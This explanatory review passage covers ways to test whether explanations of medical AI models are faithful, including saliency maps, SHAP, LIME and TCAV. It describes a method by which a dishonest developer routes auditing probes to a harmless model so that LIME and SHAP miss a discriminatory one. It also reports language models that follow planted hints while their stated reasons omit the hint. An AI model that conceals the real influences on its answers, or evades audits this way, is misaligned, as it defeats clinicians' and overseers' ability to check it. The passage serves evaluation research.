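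For images, the smallest change that flips a network's classification is often barely visible, so a radiologist might be shown two scans that look identical. A useful counterfactual scan has to differ visibly from the original and still look like a real patient's.

### Similar cases and prototypes

A developer can also explain a prediction by showing past patients whom the network treats as similar. Developers usually record the network's internal numbers for every training patient, then find the patients whose numbers are closest to the new patient's. A doctor might see five earlier scans with their confirmed diagnoses. The doctor would not learn why the network treats the scans as similar, and the reason could be that they came from the same scanner, not that they show the same disease.

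The prototype networks described in the previous section make such comparisons as part of the prediction, so their explanations are not post-hoc. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced one called ProtoPNet, which they tested on birds and cars. It divides an image into a 7 by 7 grid and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then compares the patches with about ten prototypes for each class. If D is the distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is:

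log((D² + 1) / (D² + ε))

Here ε is a very small number, so the similarity is large when D is near zero and close to zero when D is large. For each prototype, the network keeps only the similarity of the most similar patch, then adds up the weighted similarities. In one photograph, the similarity was 3.954 to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same class, so the user sees the same patch that the network uses for comparison. But the network's similarity scores may not match what people see as similar. According to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), noise and image compression can corrupt these scores. The same review describes a version of ProtoPNet that classified Covid-19 and pneumonia on chest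 X-rays. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain the prototypes, so even a built-in explanation may need a post-hoc one.

### Concepts that doctors already use

Pixels and patches are not the terms in which doctors make a diagnosis. An eye specialist looks for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to measure whether a trained network responds to such a concept:

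1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the numbers in one of its layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction in which it separates them, v, represents the concept.
4. For each image of a given diagnosis, calculate whether moving the layer's numbers slightly in direction v would raise the score for that diagnosis.
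5. Report the share of images for which it would.

The calculation in step 4 is ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to the layer's numbers. Since step 5 counts only whether the result is positive, a TCAV score of 0.9 means that the concept raises the diagnosis score in 90% of images, though the increase could be tiny in every one of them. The TCAV score also describes a whole class of images, so it cannot explain the prediction for one patient.

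Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 in photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, the concepts that doctors consider relevant scored highly. For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade also scored highly. This was consistent with a known error, in which the network often labelled grade 1 eyes as grade 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance, but TCAV provides no way to make such a correction.

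Even a meaningless set of images produces a direction v. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores are not consistently different from 0.5. Even if a concept passes this test, v may not represent what its name suggests. When they made a direction from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, perhaps because of the executives' suits. If every example of a retinal sign came from one clinic, the direction might partly represent that clinic's camera.

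TCAV also tests only the concepts that someone thinks to collect, so it cannot reveal a pattern that nobody suspects.

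## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM produce an explanation for any prediction, whether or not the explanation is accurate. Researchers therefore need ways to test explanations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels:

- Experts on real tasks: doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations, and researchers measure whether they make fewer errors. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.
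- People on simplified tasks: volunteers, who may be laypeople, choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
- Proxies without people: a program calculates a score, such as the number of features in an explanation.

The third level is the cheapest, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where experiments with people have already validated the proxy. For example, a method that gives shorter explanations is an improvement only if someone has shown that shorter explanations work better. They also accept proxies when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

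Tests of whether an explanation matches the model mostly belong to this third level because doctors can report whether they understand an explanation, but cannot tell by looking at it whether it describes the model correctly. A program can check that by changing the input or the model and recording what happens. Only experiments with people can show whether a good score goes with better understanding.

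### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness to the model is different from plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what an expert expects. The asthma graph in the additive pneumonia model was useful because it was faithful but implausible. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous. If a network detected Covid-19 from text markers on the film but its heat map highlighted the lungs, a radiologist would have no reason to object to the map, and the error would go unnoticed.

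An explanation may be implausible because the model relies on something irrelevant or because the explanation misdescribes a sensible model. Developers should repair the model in the first case and discard the explanation in the second, so they need to test separately whether the explanation is faithful to the model. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical imaging from the US Food and Drug Administration, treats consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness as separate criteria, to be checked in that order.

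Faithfulness also comes in degrees. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* proposes a formal definition that divides a model's calculation into steps. For each step, it multiplies how accurately the explanation describes the step by how much the available evidence could explain, and adds up the results. The definition can therefore accommodate an explanation that describes one layer of a network correctly and leaves out the rest. It is hard to apply to a large network because someone would first have to know what each step does. Most practical tests measure only how the output responds to changes.

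### Deletion and insertion

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the prediction most. In the sepsis example, removing lactate lowers the predicted risk from 60% to 20%, the risk with confusion alone. Removing confusion instead lowers it only to 30%, the risk with lactate alone. An explanation that ranks lactate first, as SHAP's does, therefore passes the test.

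For images, a program deletes the pixels in order of importance and plots the predicted probability after each step. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so lower is better. The insertion score works in the opposite direction, by starting from a blurred or blank image and restoring the most important pixels first, so higher is better. da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, also uses a third version:

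AOPC = (1/K) × Σ [ f(x) − f(xₖ) ]

Here f(x) is the original probability, f(xₖ) is the probability after k deletions, and K is the number of steps. The result is the average fall in probability. In the sepsis example, K is 2, and the risk is 10% after both deletions. If lactate is deleted first, the risk falls 40 and then 50 percentage points below its original value, an average of 45. Deleting confusion first gives an average of 40.

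da Silva applied these scores to three networks that look for spread of breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node tissue. SHAP did best, with an average fall of 0.61. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, scored 0.57, a version of LIME 0.53 and the original Grad-CAM 0.44.

These scores depend only on the order in which an explanation ranks the features. SHAP gives lactate 30 points and confusion 20, but an explanation that gave them 49 and 1 would get the same deletion score.

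The program must also replace the pixels it deletes. da Silva used the image's average colour for deletion and a blurred image as the starting point for insertion. A tissue image with flat patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is unusual, not because the deleted pixels mattered. SHAP has the same problem with absent features, but here it affects the test as well as the explanation.

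Such scores can be misleading. In a chest X-ray test in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a mask that revealed random parts of the image reached 0.683 on an insertion-type score, higher than Grad-CAM (0.594) and a related method, Score-CAM (0.491). The random mask may have an advantage because it reveals a little of everything, whereas Grad-CAM reveals one patch and leaves the rest blurred. The researchers advise caution with the score, partly because it conflicted with their visual judgement of which maps were well focused. That conflict is a weaker reason for caution than the random mask's high score, because a focused map may still be unfaithful.

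Some diseases may not suit the test. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* reports deletion and insertion scores for 20 photographs of the retina, five for each of four classes. For glaucoma, insertion scored higher than deletion (0.446 against 0.331), as it should. For cataract, insertion scored slightly lower (0.618 against 0.640). A cataract clouds the whole photograph, so there may be no small region for a map to highlight, but five images are too few to confirm this.

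### Removing features and retraining

In 2019 Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a method called remove-and-retrain to avoid the problem of strange images. Researchers delete the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new network is trained on images with blanked-out patches, the altered test images are no longer unlike its training data. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels held information that the network could not get from the remaining pixels. On collections of ordinary photographs, several popular methods did no better in this test than choosing pixels at random.

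Remove-and-retrain takes a lot of computation, because new networks must be trained for each explanation method and each amount of deletion. It also tests retrained models rather than the one in use. As in the earlier inhaler example, a pneumonia model retrained without the asthma diagnosis can rely on inhaler prescriptions instead and lose almost no accuracy, so an explanation that correctly ranked asthma first would fail the test. Clinical records contain many such substitutes. The method is therefore better for finding information that appears only once in the data than for finding what a particular model uses.

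### Randomising the model

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced another check, which changes the network rather than the image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned about the disease, so a map that describes that learning should change completely. If the map hardly changes, it probably shows features of the image itself, such as its edges.

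This check can expose a bad method, but a method that passes may still be bad, because its maps could change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. The check also needs a threshold for how much change is enough. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) uses a sensible one, requiring that the map after randomisation resemble the original no more than the maps of two different patients resemble each other.

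### Saliency maps on chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues ran one of the first broad tests of saliency maps on medical images. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in one set of 10,675 X-rays and pneumonia in another of 14,863, then applied eight saliency methods. Doctors had outlined the disease in these images, so the team could compare each map with the outline.

Their measure of overlap combines precision, the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, with recall, the share of the outline that the map highlights. It averages over all brightness thresholds for counting a pixel as highlighted, and a perfect score is 1. The team also laid the average outline from earlier patients over every new X-ray, as a deliberately crude alternative to a saliency map.

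| What marks the diseased area | Overlap, collapsed lung | Overlap, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline from earlier patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which highlights whole regions, was significantly better than the average outline, which is the same for every patient. But XRAI failed the randomisation check on both data sets, because its maps changed too little when the network's weights were randomised. Grad-CAM and two methods based on guided backpropagation passed on both. Five of the eight methods failed the check on the collapsed-lung data, and two failed it on the pneumonia data.

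Saporta and colleagues added a human benchmark in 2022 by comparing how well saliency maps and radiologists marked the same findings. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, they tested seven methods on several kinds of network. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

Newer tests have not removed the concern. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core. The tissue study by da Silva is more encouraging. It measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the pathologists' outline, divided by the total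 area the two cover. Grad-CAM++ reached 0.52 on the best network, and Grad-CAM 0.38. However, the study included only patches that the network had correctly classified as cancer, so it did not assess the maps that accompany mistakes, where a pathologist would most need an accurate one.

### What overlap with a radiologist's outline proves

A radiologist's outline marks the disease, which may not be what the network used. Low overlap between it and the map can mean the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the network relies on something outside the lesion. For example, a network might detect a collapsed lung from the tube doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly, even though it revealed a serious fault in the network.

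High overlap is ambiguous too. In the pneumonia test by Arun and colleagues, two smoothed gradient methods overlapped with the outlines better when the network's weights were random than when it was trained. For two others, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, training made no significant difference to the overlap. So the overlap for these four methods did not come from what the network had learned about pneumonia. Arun and colleagues also cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation, so neither overlap nor expert approval can safely replace a test on the model.

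Overlap does test the narrower question of whether a map can guide a doctor to the disease. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps were not originally meant for this, but clinical researchers use them for it. They convincingly advise hospitals that want to know where the disease is to train a network to locate it, since such networks did better in both tests.

da Silva draws a bolder conclusion from overlap. The more accurate networks had maps that agreed better with pathologists, with a correlation of 0.81 over 15 combinations of method and network, and da Silva takes this as indirect evidence that the networks learned the right features. But the 15 combinations came from only three networks, which is too few to establish such a pattern.

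Researchers can make a similar comparison with tabular data. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will trigger an alarm in the next eight hours. They checked whether the feature that contributed most to a correct prediction was the vital sign that later set off the alarm. For 37% of the predictions from a boosted-tree model, the top feature was administrative, such as the length of stay, which can never set off an alarm. SHAP may still have described the model accurately in those cases, because the feature was a useful predictor even though a nurse could not treat it.

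### Stability

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Stability matters to doctors because if two nearly identical patients get the same risk score for opposite reasons, at least one set of reasons is suspect. To measure it, researchers add a little random noise to a patient's data, explain the prediction again and add up the changes in the attributions. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that small amounts of noise made SHAP explanations for eye images substantially less stable.

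A stable explanation can still be useless, since a method that returned the same map for every patient would be perfectly stable. Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice from different starting points and compared the two sets of maps on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. XRAI was the most repeatable method, scoring 0.643 for collapsed lungs and 0.836 for pneumonia. But its maps also stayed similar when the network was randomised, so XRAI may be repeatable partly because its maps depend too little on the network.

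An unstable explanation can still be faithful. If a patient's lactate is just above the point where a decision tree splits, a tiny drop can move the patient to another branch and change the true reasons for the prediction. Two equally accurate networks may also have learned different cues, in which case their maps should differ. The results for SmoothGrad are still worrying. It averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, and its maps from the two networks had a similarity of only 0.176 for collapsed lungs.

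Explanation methods can also add noise of their own. In *Quantifying Explainable AI-introduced signal noise on ECG data with Spectral Entropy*, Kelly and Blake (2026) measured how scattered the explanations were for a network that classifies heart rhythms. Lower values mean a cleaner signal. Grad-CAM averaged 1.07, while GradientSHAP, a faster relative of SHAP, averaged 9.16. In an example of an abnormal beat, however, GradientSHAP's highest peaks fell on the part of the trace that an expert would use, and Grad-CAM's curve missed it. Grad-CAM produces only six numbers for this network, and the software stretches them over 3,600 points in time, so the result will always look smooth. Kelly and Blake note that their measure captures precision, not accuracy.

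### When methods disagree

If two methods give different reasons for the same prediction, a doctor needs to know which to believe. Brankovic and colleagues measured how often this happens with records from two Australian hospitals. They explained a boosted-tree model with SHAP, and a neural network with both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces the output back through the neurons. When predicting deterioration, the explanations agreed on the most important feature for 84% of patients, on the top two for 20%, and on the top three for fewer than 3%. When predicting which children would return to hospital within 30 days, they agreed on the top feature for 55% and on the top two for fewer than 1%.

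These figures overstate the disagreement between methods because the explanations were not all of the same model, and a neural network and a set of trees can reach the same prediction in different ways. Rankings can also differ because they include different but related measurements, such as a patient's current oxygen saturation in one and the lowest value of the day in another. The team's clinical adviser therefore considered a comparison of exact ranks uninformative, and the researchers instead counted shared features and measured the correlation between whole rankings, using measures from earlier work by Krishna and colleagues.

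Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, provide a cleaner comparison because they applied LIME and SHAP to the same random forest for each of four public healthcare data sets. They compared how the two methods ranked the top five features, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Average agreement was 0.66 for early signs of diabetes, 0.46 for caesarean births, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease.

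Disagreement does not require a mistake by either method. In the sepsis example, SHAP's 30 points for lactate and 20 for confusion rest on the marginal choice, which fills in confusion from all patients. Suppose an analyst makes the conditional choice instead, and five in eight patients with high lactate are confused. The expected risk for lactate alone rises from 30% to 45%. With the other three figures unchanged, the calculation is:

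| Order | Points for lactate | Points for confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 35 (from 10% to 45%) | 15 (from 45% to 60%) |
| Confusion first | 40 (from 20% to 60%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 37.5 | 12.5 |

Lactate is now three times as important as confusion, instead of one and a half times. The patient, the model and the prediction are the same, and both sets of numbers add up to 50. A doctor who sees only the final numbers cannot know which choice the software made.

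da Silva suggests showing pathologists the regions on which at least two of three methods agree. This would filter out the quirks of a single method, but agreement is not proof. Methods that all blank out parts of an image can share the errors that blanking causes.

### Deliberately fooling LIME and SHAP

The tests so far assume an honest developer. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest one could hide what a model does from LIME and SHAP. Both methods learn about a model by feeding it altered records, and many of these look unlike any real person. A developer can exploit this as follows:

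1. Build the model that will make the real predictions, for instance one that ranks patients for treatment by their insurance.
2. Build a harmless model that ranks them by lactate.
3. Train a third model to tell real records from the altered ones that LIME or SHAP creates.
4. Combine the three, so that real records go to the first model and altered ones to the second.

Every real patient is then ranked by insurance, but LIME and SHAP mostly sample the harmless model's outputs and identify lactate as the most important feature. Slack and colleagues demonstrated the attack with criminal-justice and credit records, hiding models that discriminated by race or sex.

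A deletion test could miss the deception because it also uses altered records. When the test deleted lactate, the harmless model would make the prediction, and the false explanation would appear faithful. A hospital would do better to compare predictions for real patients who are similar except for their insurance, or to demand access to the model's code.

Few vendors may have a motive to carry out this attack, but the weakness it exploits is also present in models built without any intent to deceive. An explanation built from a model's predictions for unrealistic patients may describe behaviour that the model never shows with real ones.

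### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even if a model wasn't built to mislead and its attributions are calculated correctly, they may not show a doctor how the predicted risk would change if a measurement changed. Suppose two models predict risk from lactate alone, and the software compares a patient whose lactate is 4 with a reference value of 1. In model A, the risk rises steadily from 10% at 1 to 40% at 4 and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 10% at 1 to a peak of 50% at 3, then falls to 40% at 4 and keeps falling. The contributions must add up to the difference in risk from the reference, so lactate gets 30 percentage points in both models. Yet a slightly lower lactate would reduce the patient's predicted risk in model A and increase it in model B.

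Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any attribution such a method could give a feature, and any way the prediction could vary with that feature near the patient, the class contains a model with exactly that attribution and that behaviour. Nobody can therefore work out the local behaviour from the attribution alone. Someone who uses only the attribution to decide whether the risk rises or falls with lactate can do no better than guess.

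Despite the theorem, the 30 points correctly measure how far the prediction is from the reference. The theorem also does not show how often real clinical models behave like model B. The problem does not arise for logistic regression, because the sign of each weight determines the direction of that input's effect. A direct test is to run the model again with a lactate of 3.8, which would distinguish A from B.

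The proof relies on models that can bend many times. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and describes this as more surprising because the functions are so simple. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. In the sepsis example, the 20 points of risk that appear only when lactate and confusion are both present could go to the pair instead of being split equally between the two. The explanation would be longer, but a doctor could see that the combination matters.

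### How the evaluator's choices affect the verdict

Many evaluations now combine several of these tests. Qureshi and colleagues calculated six metrics for five methods on their four healthcare data sets. SHAP had perfect fidelity on all four, but the researchers point out that this follows from the method's design. They measured fidelity by checking whether SHAP's contributions added up to the forest's prediction, which they always do in the version of SHAP for decision trees. Both explanations of the sepsis patient would pass this test, and so would one with all 50 points assigned to confusion.

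LIME's fidelity depended on how it was measured. On the diabetic eye disease data, the probabilities predicted by LIME's linear model differed from the forest's by 0.17 on average, giving a fidelity of 0.83. But the linear model assigned the same label as the forest to only 54% of patients, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The breast cancer results show why such metrics should not be read alone. Two models in the table come with their own explanations. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that includes pairs of features, and TabNet is a neural network that selects features for each patient. The third column counts the features with at least a tenth of the weight of the most important one, and the fourth gives the total change in the explanation after noise is added.

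| Explanation and model | Accuracy of the model | Features in the explanation | Change after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, random forest | 97.1% | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| LIME, random forest | 97.1% | 9.9 | 0.042 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 97.7% | 28.4 | 0.018 |
| TabNet | 43.3% | 6.2 | 0.000 |

TabNet has the shortest and most stable explanations, but it misclassifies most patients. Even if the explanations describe the model well, the model is not useful. Qureshi and colleagues warn against interpreting its explanation scores without considering its accuracy.

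The noise in the last column is also artificial. The program added small random numbers to every feature, including those that code categories as whole numbers, so a "yes" recorded as 1 might become 1.01, which matches no real change in a patient. A tree that separates "no" from "yes" at 0.5 would treat both values the same, and its explanation would look stable for that reason alone. Qureshi and colleagues therefore say that these scores are not evidence of stability under clinically meaningful changes.

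Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule, and improving one of its scores can worsen another. With the strictest setting on the eye-disease data, its rules agreed with the forest for 96% of the patients they covered, but they averaged 17 conditions and covered about 1% of patients.

Similar choices affect tests on images. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) compared heat maps with the same target drawn as a filled region, a boundary, a box or a point. It also varied the measure of agreement. One measure divides the shared area by the total area, another checks only whether the brightest spot is inside the target, and a third measures the distance between shapes. Each has a "soft" version, which uses the brightness of every pixel, and a "hard" version, which first applies a threshold so that each pixel counts as either in or out.

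Moving from soft to hard versions changed the rankings, even though the maps were the same. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), was 0.67 for simple two-dimensional shapes, 0.42 for brain tumours and −0.17 for chest scans of patients with suspected Covid-19. On the chest scans, the best-matching way of drawing the target changed for three of the four explanation methods. Coarse, compact maps such as Grad-CAM's tended to match boxes, so an evaluator who has only boxes may favour Grad-CAM without intending to. By contrast, da Silva found the same order of methods at three thresholds, but kept the same measure and type of outline throughout. Karagoz and colleagues recommend using several measures and reporting how results vary with the threshold. They add that high agreement with an outline does not establish faithfulness, whatever the settings.

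Chance can affect test results as much as design does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which is not about medicine, examines automatically written descriptions of features inside a model. For one feature, five random draws led to almost identical descriptions, but their scores on one test ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. On another test, all five scored 0.650. An evaluator who ran the first test only once could have judged nearly the same description useless or good, depending on the draw.

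### A composite interpretability score

Some evaluators go further and reduce interpretability to a single number. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, rank models that developers have trained on many tables and can adapt to a new clinical task. Interpretability is one of six dimensions, alongside others such as privacy and fairness. It is a weighted sum of four scores:

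- how clearly the model identifies the features behind a prediction, and whether experts would expect them
- how comprehensible the model's structure is
- whether similar patients get similar explanations
- how accurately methods such as SHAP and LIME describe individual predictions

These are sensible things to measure, and the last two correspond to stability and faithfulness. But the researchers inferred all the scores from published descriptions of the models rather than measuring them. Each score starts at 10 and loses a point for every relevant property the model lacks. For the four interpretability scores, the only relevant property is whether the model provides interpretable outputs or feature importance.

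All four scores are therefore 10 if the model has this property and 9 if it does not. Whatever weights a hospital chooses, the total is either 100% or 90% of the maximum, so it shows only whether the model has the property. In the iron deficiency screening example, SAINT scored 190 out of 190 and the other seven leading models scored 171.

That question is also a poor guide to faithfulness, because SHAP and LIME can explain a model that has no explanation tools of its own, and built-in feature importance can be misleading. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues state that their scores are estimates and no substitute for testing, and they leave the measurements to future work. They also publish the rules behind every score, so readers can see that a 10-point difference in interpretability reflects a single entry in a checklist.

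## Explanations written by language models

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are separate methods applied to a model to explain its output, but a large language model can write reasons for its own output. It is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a patient's notes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generates both the diagnosis and the reasons for it in this way.

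*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a language model that explains its diagnoses. For one patient, it diagnosed acute liver failure and gave three accurate reasons. It added that the diagnosis was uncertain because the notes did not meet the criterion of no previous cirrhosis. A doctor can check these reasons against the notes, but this shows only that they are medically sound. The model could have written the same sentences even if its diagnosis had depended on something else, such as a phrase typical of one hospital ward.

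### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model calculates each token from all the text so far, so reasoning written before the answer, known as chain-of-thought, can influence the answer. A justification written afterwards cannot, although it may still describe the real influences correctly.

Even reasoning written before the answer may have no effect on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from question to answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut around it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models often keep generating reasoning long after their answer is fixed. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. Such reasoning is unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what drove the answer.

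Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before writing a response for the user. Companies often withhold the full trace of their best models, so a doctor may see only the response.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's text hides an influence by adding one themselves:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option.
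3. Find the cases in which the answer switches to that option.
4. Check whether the reasons mention the hint.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested the effect of hints on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which may have missed subtle ones.

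Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran a much larger test with 8,627 questions. They added either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they checked whether the model's text mentioned the addition.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response mentioned the evidence | Response mentioned the assertion |
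|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 14-billion-parameter version | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often, and the models' responses mentioned it less often. An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by 4.

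The last two columns include responses in which the model resisted the addition, so a response that does not mention the addition was not necessarily influenced by it. GPT-5.4 had followed the assertion in 61% of the responses that did not mention it, but had followed the false evidence in only 2% of the responses that did not mention that evidence.

The reasoning traces mentioned the addition much more often, in 81% to 98% of cases for the two models whose traces the researchers could read. The researchers also used another language model to detect misled answers, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. It caught 78% of misled answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32% when it read any model's responses. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the detector's instructions after studying the same data. Without those instructions,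 it caught 46% from the same traces and at most 18% from responses. A hospital that buys a model without access to its traces is therefore much less likely to notice such errors.

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,804 medical questions with seven types of hint, including invented guidelines and suggestions from the user. Its faithfulness formula counts how often a model both switches to the hinted answer and acknowledges the hint. As written, the formula would give a score of zero to a model that resisted every hint, so the faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the paper's separate score for resistance to hints.

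### Altering the reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Researchers can examine faithfulness by intervening on the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests of this kind that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the reasoning drives the answer, inserting a mistake should tend to change the answer, and paraphrasing should not.

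Linzmayer and Elhadad combined this approach with the hint test. They took 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model had followed a false addition without mentioning it, cut each trace at various points, and attached the first part to the original question, without the addition. The model then completed the answer 30 times from each cut. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the addition was false evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The traces therefore carried the addition's influence to the answer, even though they did not mention its source. This supports part of the objection, but a doctor reading such a trace would still not learn why the reasoning had gone wrong. The late rise after an assertion may also be normal, since the researchers did not compare these traces with ones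 from unaltered questions.

Xu and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning had much less influence on their answers. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of up to four medical question sets. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted a neutral sentence, and let the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero. They also had nine of the models answer without reasoning. The median difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points, but three of the nine were about 11 to 15 points less accurate with reasoning.

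Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, report the opposite for two models that answer questions about medical images. They changed one detail in a model's reasoning, such as whether a finding was present, and made the model answer immediately. On yes-or-no and similar questions where the edit should have changed the answer, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. When the researchers presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures fell to 33.3% and 55.9%. Answers followed swaps of left and right less often than most other edits, in 17.2% and 47.4% of cases, though these figures are based on only 29 and 38 questions.

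The two studies are compatible. The models that Xu and colleagues tested could work out the answer again from the intact question, whereas Bhowal and Mahanta's test did not allow this. LLaVA-Med's reasoning also averaged only 11 words. If a question asks whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is "the heart appears enlarged", editing the reasoning effectively edits the answer. The high figure shows that the answer usually agrees with the sentence before it, which is weaker evidence about a long argument.

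The faithfulness of written reasoning probably also depends on the type of question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Many exam questions test recall, so a model may not need written steps to answer them. It could need them for a complicated dose calculation, and its reasoning might then be more faithful.

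### Changing the patient

A third kind of test changes the patient instead of the reasoning. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, removed one detail at a time from 30 MedQA questions about hypothetical patients. They ran each version 50 times and measured the detail's effect on the answers as follows:

effect = Σ P′(y) × log(P′(y) / P(y))

Here P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the change. The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. With two possible answers, a fall from 90% to 60% for one of them gives an effect of about 0.31. The researchers then counted how often the explanations cited each detail as an influence, and calculated the correlation between these rates and the effects. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

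GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order means little. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The fact that she was alert and oriented on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

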